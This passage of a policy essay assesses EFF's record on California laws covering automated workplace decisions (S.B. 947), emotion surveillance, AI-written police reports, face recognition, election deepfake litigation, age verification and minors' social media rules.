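Much of the narrowing came after June 2026, when the bill still covered contractors and required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation." It also banned software that predicted workers' behavior for use in employment decisions. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that later amendments changed "worker" to "employee," removed deactivation from the bill, and replaced the copy of a worker's data with a description.

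Dropping contractors from the law's coverage was the biggest loss. Gig companies generally classify drivers like those in the 2025 letter as contractors, so the law would not help these drivers unless they could show they were employees.

A change from "or" to "and" also matters. S.B. 7 would have barred employers from using an ADS to "predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their rights. S.B. 947 bars them from using one to "predict and take adverse action." The Assembly committee described a product that gives groups of employees a "Union Vulnerability Index." An employer could argue that S.B. 947 lets it calculate such an index as long as it doesn't punish anyone as a result.

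The new law is stronger than S.B. 7 in some ways. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. Once the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used an ADS for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts this burden refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out termination, though the rest of the sentence suggests that legislators meant to include it. Employers will probably argue that the burden doesn't shift in termination cases.

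In June, business groups complained that the bill was not tailored to cases in which employers discipline or fire people "solely based on automated tools." By the end of August, it applied almost only to those cases. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state bans sole reliance on an automated decision system for these decisions.

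Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counted the law among EFF's wins and called it a vital protection. The win was smaller than the one EFF's coalition had described to the committee in June, when it praised the bill for requiring "independent corroboration" and for stopping employers from punishing people over predictions.

### One dismissal under the new law

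S.B. 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily", and Mintz noted that S.B. 7 did not define "primarily" either. An employer has to decide which of three situations it is in. If the software makes the decision alone, the dismissal is illegal. If the software is the main reason, the employer must have a person corroborate the decision and must give the worker a notice. If the software is a minor factor, the employer does not have to do either.

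Suppose that in August 2027 a warehouse's software counts the items each employee scans. It reports that an employee named Dana has been below target for three weeks and recommends dismissal. Dana's scanner was broken for several of those days, so many of the items Dana packed were not counted.

The warehouse would break the law if the software sent the dismissal letter by itself, so a manager reviews the case. If the manager asks the shift supervisor, learns about the scanner and concludes that the output is misleading, the warehouse can't use it to fire Dana. But the law also lets the manager corroborate the decision with the data behind the output, so a hurried manager could check that the scan log matches the report and approve the dismissal.

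Dana would then receive a notice that the warehouse relied primarily on an ADS and that a person corroborated the result. Dana could ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data, and might spot the days with hardly any scans. But the law gives Dana no right to correct the log or appeal the decision. Dana also could not sue under it, since only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirms. Dana could complain to the commissioner, who could investigate and order temporary relief, but the warehouse would have a good defense if the manager had checked the scan log.

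The warehouse might say it relied mainly on the manager's judgment and used the software as background. It would have to prove that, so the burden of proof may matter more than the ban on relying solely on software.

### Emotions and brain data

Newsom also signed A.B. 1883. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. As of May, the bill also barred employers from drawing inferences from a worker's gait and from using surveillance tools to infer that a worker was engaged in legally protected activity, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). The final text omits both bans, and a Senate committee struck workers' right to sue, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* noted.

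Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice made her struggle with software that scored her empathy. A.B. 1883 might stop such scoring, although an employer could argue that an empathy score measures how well a worker handles calls, not how she feels. The law also exempts tools used "to ensure safety," a phrase it does not define. Because the ban protects employees, it does not seem to cover the job interviews that EFF had complained about, in which AI judges a candidate's tone of voice.

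### Hiring, and decisions outside work

Some of the best evidence against automated decisions comes from hiring, where S.B. 947 does the least. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how the journalist Hilke Schellmann kept getting high scores from a hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

The privacy agency's rules partly fill this gap. They are one of two sets of AI regulations that California finalized in 2025, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. From January 2027, businesses subject to the CCPA that use software to make significant decisions about people must tell them beforehand, explain the result on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules cover decisions about hiring, pay, loans, housing and health care, and S.B. 947 leaves them in force.

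But the rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. An earlier draft also covered behavioral advertising and software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped both after businesses and Newsom objected. EFF had praised S.B. 7 for covering software that only assists human decisions, so the final rules cover much less than EFF wanted from that bill.

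The rules at least define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Dana's hurried manager would fail that test, so the warehouse would owe Dana the rights in the agency's rules.

Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower threshold. As passed, it applied when an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, a term that included any AI output that helped with the decision and could change the outcome. Under that definition, adding a human reviewer would not have exempted a company. A company that turned someone down for a job or a loan would have had to give them an explanation, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

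EFF called the law "far from perfect" but valued the visibility it gave people into these decisions. EFF also reported that several AI companies were lobbying to delay and weaken the law. That August, legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026.

### Police reports written by AI

One of EFF's concerns about AI in policing is its use in writing police reports. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer then edits. EFF found in 2025 that the product did not keep those drafts. If a report was wrong, a defense lawyer had no way to tell whether the mistake came from the software or the officer, and an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the software.

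S.B. 524, which EFF supported and Newsom signed in October 2025, addresses this problem by requiring police to disclose in a report if they used AI to write any part of it, and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are correct. The police department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software used.

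None of this stops the software from mishearing a conversation. It does let someone outside the department find the error later.

### Face recognition and the word "sole"

A.B. 1814, a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Phil Ting, would have barred police from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest, a search or a warrant. Ting presented it as a limit on the technology, and police chiefs supported it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814 (Ting)* noted that the bill also encouraged officers to "examine results with care."

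EFF opposed the bill because police can easily find a second basis that depends on the first. They can run a suspect's image through a database, get a match and put that person's photo in a lineup. The software has picked someone who resembles the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same person. EFF argued that the bill would have counted that lineup as a second technique.

Detroit police took this kind of extra step after a false facial recognition match and still arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, at home in front of his wife and children. Williams said they had done exactly what A.B. 1814 would require, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to make arrests based on a lineup that directly follows a match. This rule is much better because it requires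 evidence that doesn't come from the software.

ACLU California Action (2024) also said that people had no way to find out that police had used face recognition on them, so they could hardly enforce the limit. This weakens the bill's most useful feature, which would have treated a violation as false arrest, with damages of up to $25,000. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that feature.

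There was a reasonable case for passing the bill anyway, since its defeat left California without even this weak statewide limit. EFF answered that police departments and face recognition companies already said a match alone couldn't justify an arrest, so the bill would have changed little while giving the practice the state's approval. It had made a similar argument against A.B. 642, an earlier bill by Ting, noting that several California cities had banned government use of the technology. Tsukayama's article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, "Trends in biometric information regulation in the USA," covers biometric laws at both levels of government.

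EFF's criticism of A.B. 1814 also applies to much of S.B. 947. The manager who checks the scan log is doing roughly what the police do with the lineup. Rechecking the data the software used has some value because it can show that the software drew a bad conclusion, but it can't show that the data was wrong.

EFF still had grounds for treating the two bills differently. S.B. 947 requires employers to tell workers that they relied on software, and it can make employers prove that they followed the rules. A.B. 1814 gave suspects no such notice. EFF also wants governments to stop using face recognition, while it accepts that employers will use software to manage people. But legislators removed the requirement for an independent investigation, which was the best answer to the problem EFF had identified in A.B. 1814. Restoring it would take an amendment, because the law expressly lets the reviewer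 rely on the system's own data.

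## Deepfakes, age checks and other limits on online speech

A.B. 1814 is one of many bills that EFF has opposed while sharing the concerns behind them. Most of the others limit what people can post or read online. EFF accepts that a faked video can mislead voters and that social media can harm teenagers, but it usually objects to the remedy. A ban on deceptive posts also covers jokes and opinions that the First Amendment protects. If people can sue a platform for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, the platform will take down too much. A site can't treat children differently until it knows which users are children, which often means collecting personal data from everyone.

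### Two laws against election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it, and Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to their own timeline, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

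The first law, A.B. 2655, would have required large online platforms to block certain realistic fakes around elections. These were fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something the candidate hadn't and were likely to hurt the candidate's reputation or chances. Platforms would also have had to label certain other fakes. They would have had 36 hours to answer a user's report and 72 hours to remove or label the post. State officials and others could have sued over posts a platform wrongly left up, but the law provided no penalty for wrongly removing posts.

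A.B. 2839 applied to the people who spread the fakes, including those who only republished them. It covered false depictions of candidates, election officials and voting machines, and it took effect immediately. Satire was legal only with a disclaimer, which Kohls's lawyers said was too large to fit on his videos. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue for damages.

EFF argued that both laws probably violated the First Amendment and that A.B. 2655 also conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. EFF also objected that A.B. 2839 burdened websites and newspapers that had no part in making a fake. The law did burden them, although it exempted broadcasters and websites from damages.

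Lawmakers had good reason to worry about political deepfakes. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice telling them not to go to the polls. An expert for the state testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to correct. EPIC, which often sides with EFF on privacy, filed a brief defending A.B. 2839, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025).

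### How the courts ruled

Judge John Mendez blocked most of A.B. 2839 on October 2, 2024, fifteen days after Newsom signed it. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel," as quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The state did not appeal that order. In January 2025 the parties agreed to put A.B. 2655 on hold as well.

Mendez permanently struck down A.B. 2839 on August 29, 2025. His opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, began with what the law restricted. It applied only to speech about candidates and elections that could do harm, so it banned a deepfake that made a candidate look foolish but allowed one that made the same candidate look heroic. Courts treat that as viewpoint discrimination and apply strict scrutiny, upholding such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive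 means available.

Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them, which satisfied the first half of the test. But he found the law far too broad. The Supreme Court has held that even a deliberate lie can be protected speech, and the traditional exceptions for defamation and fraud require actual harm. A.B. 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely," and it let almost anybody sue. He also found the law too vague for speakers to know what it banned.

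The opinion suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who were actually harmed. The first kind of law could probably cover a call like the one in New Hampshire, one of the lawmakers' best examples. It wouldn't cover a fake confession released two days before an election. The candidate could sue for defamation, but probably couldn't win before the votes were counted.

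Mendez thought fact-checking could do much to counter deepfakes, and he cited evidence about Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. This is the least convincing part of his opinion, because a note on X doesn't help someone who heard the lie in a phone call.

Mendez blocked A.B. 2655 on different grounds. Section 230 bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to remove or label a post is what a publisher does. That August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against X and the video platform Rumble. Mendez did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The state then agreed not to enforce it against other services that Section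 230 protects.

In January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reinstate the law, MediaPost reported in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The state argues that A.B. 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice about the posts it covers. X answered in March that Section 230 protects every decision to edit, remove or publish users' posts. X has the better argument, because the state's reading would let a legislature get around Section 230 for any kind of post by requiring platforms to remove it.

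EFF's prediction about Section 230 has held up so far, though the Ninth Circuit could still reverse the decision. No court has ruled on EFF's First Amendment objection to A.B. 2655. Mendez agreed that the law would push platforms to censor too much, but this is untested because the state never got to enforce it.

EFF was also right that A.B. 2839 was unconstitutional, but it deserves less credit for foresight because its review of the session came out after Mendez had blocked the law. The burden on republishers, which EFF had stressed, was only one of many defects he found. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking another state deepfake law.

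Meanwhile, Section 230 has become harder for platforms to use. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warned that services would have to fight long, expensive lawsuits before they could get them dismissed. Meta can afford that, but a small forum might delete the disputed post instead, even if it would eventually have won.

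EFF has been more comfortable with a law that targets deception for a particular purpose. It helped negotiate amendments to S.B. 1001, California's 2018 bot-labeling law, that limited the law to people who use a bot to deceive someone about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. That conduct is much closer to fraud than anything A.B. 2839 covers, and the law does not restrict poetry or satire.

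### What *Paxton* changed about age checks

EFF holds that nobody should have to "provide or verify their age" to use the internet. Unlike a bartender, who usually hands a driver's license straight back, a website may keep a copy. That copy can link a person's legal name to what they read, and hackers can steal it. People without an ID may be unable to use the site at all.

One of the bills EFF helped stop in 2024, A.B. 3080, would have given pornographic websites strong incentives to check visitors' ages. EFF complained that the bill didn't make clear what counted as "sexually explicit content," so young people, particularly LGBTQ youth, might lose access to lawful material. It also objected to collecting data from adults to keep children out.

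In constitutional terms, that last argument was that age checks burden adults' right to see lawful material, so courts should apply strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in 2004, when it kept a federal law on online pornography blocked. But in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

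The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the power to require proof of age, which is the ordinary way to enforce such a rule. It considered the burden on adults incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the Court should have kept strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to speech that was legal for them.

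*Paxton* removed most of EFF's constitutional case against a bill like A.B. 3080, and a new version with a clear definition would probably survive in court. EFF's privacy objection is as strong as before, because the ruling did not make the data safer, but it is now an argument more for legislators than for judges.

Teenagers have a right to read most of what is on social media, so a state can't justify an age check there simply by saying it is enforcing a valid ban on the content. EFF's *Age Verification Bills Are Unconstitutional* (2025), published that December, accordingly limited its claim to social media, general-purpose websites and app stores. It said courts had confirmed that age-verification requirements for these were "nearly impossible" to impose without violating the First Amendment.

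That was too strong, because a requirement to estimate children's ages has survived in court, at least provisionally. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Center for Democracy & Technology* (2025), EFF, the Internet Archive and others asked the Ninth Circuit to keep California's children's design code blocked. In March 2026 the court partly lifted the block. NetChoice, the technology trade group challenging the code, had failed to show that it would probably win against the age-estimation requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The court was ruling on a limited record, and NetChoice could still win with better evidence.

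EFF's prediction about S.B. 976 has also held up poorly. Senator Nancy Skinner's 2024 law restricts the personalized feeds and notifications that social media companies use to hold minors' attention. EFF said that federal law probably preempted it, that it raised serious First Amendment concerns, and that it would encourage companies to collect more personal information. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law take effect while a lawsuit against it continued, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). The court postponed ruling on the age checks, the part most relevant to EFF's privacy complaint, because they don't begin until 2027.

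### The 2026 laws on minors

In her year-end post for EFF (2025), Tsukayama described "a troubling years-long trend" of California proposals that would make every internet user verify their age to access information. She said EFF had written to the legislature about the trend earlier in the year and would work with any lawmaker on a better solution.

In 2025, California passed A.B. 1043, which will require operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to apps. The law doesn't explicitly require proof of age, but *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), an EFF post that appeared in Techdirt, argued that the law's liability rules would push companies to demand proof anyway. A follow-up bill, A.B. 1856, exempted open-source operating systems, as EFF wanted, but also extended the age-bracket system well beyond its original scope. Legislators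 dropped the extension in July 2026, according to Alajaji's *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (2026).

EFF lost the larger fight, over A.B. 1709. The bill originally banned everyone under 16 from social media, and an analysis published by the California Legislature described a duty to delete their accounts. In *Act Now to Stop California's Paternalistic and Privacy-Destroying Social Media Ban*, Buckley (2026) objected on EFF's behalf that the bill would end online anonymity for adults and take a family decision away from parents.

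Legislators then changed the bill's approach. The final law bars platforms from providing "addictive features" to users under 16 and requires them to take reasonable measures to keep those features from these users, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). It also creates a state commission on online safety. In *EFF to Governor Newsom*, Alajaji (2026) asked for a veto and said the bill still worked as a sweeping ban. Newsom signed it on September 10.

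Supporters of these laws argue that the harm comes from how companies design their products. Bonta's office said that companies use addictive features to keep children on their platforms for hours. EPIC supported A.B. 1709 because the bill bans manipulative features and leaves young people free to use the sites. Regulating design is a good answer to the First Amendment objection, because a rule against late-night notifications, for example, doesn't depend on what the notifications are about and removes nobody's posts. EPIC also reports that companies are losing in court now that they have to explain which of their design features are expressive.

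EFF's word "ban" fits the first version of A.B. 1709 much better than the last. Under the last version, a 15-year-old could keep an account on any platform that turned the features off. Some companies might find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 16, which would make EFF right about the effect, but that is a prediction about business decisions.

The privacy objection is stronger, because a platform can't withhold features from 15-year-olds without some way to tell them from adults. In EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026), Alajaji predicted that platforms would ask everyone for a government ID or a face scan, and noted that face scans have made more errors for some races and genders than for others. An earlier version of the bill let platforms use age data only to check ages and required them to delete it as soon as possible. Such rules limit what an honest company does with an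 ID, but a thief could still steal it before it is deleted. Alajaji's prediction isn't certain, because the phrase "reasonable measures" may also allow less intrusive methods, such as guessing age from an account's history.

A platform could avoid age checks by turning off the features for everyone, but few will, since the features make money. A legislature could require platforms to do so. EFF's "Privacy First" proposal would also avoid age checks, because its ban on behavioral advertising would cover users of all ages.

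Newsom signed A.B. 1709 together with 11 other bills on children's online safety. EFF had supported two of the 12, both student-backed bills on digital literacy (Liu and Alajaji, 2026, *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*). Another, A.B. 2246, replaced the design code that NetChoice was challenging in court. In its place, the bill created a duty to take reasonable steps against specified harms to children.

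That day, Newsom also signed S.B. 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as friends or partners. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found no such right to sue in the session's other AI and privacy bills. EFF has wanted the same right in the CCPA since 2019.
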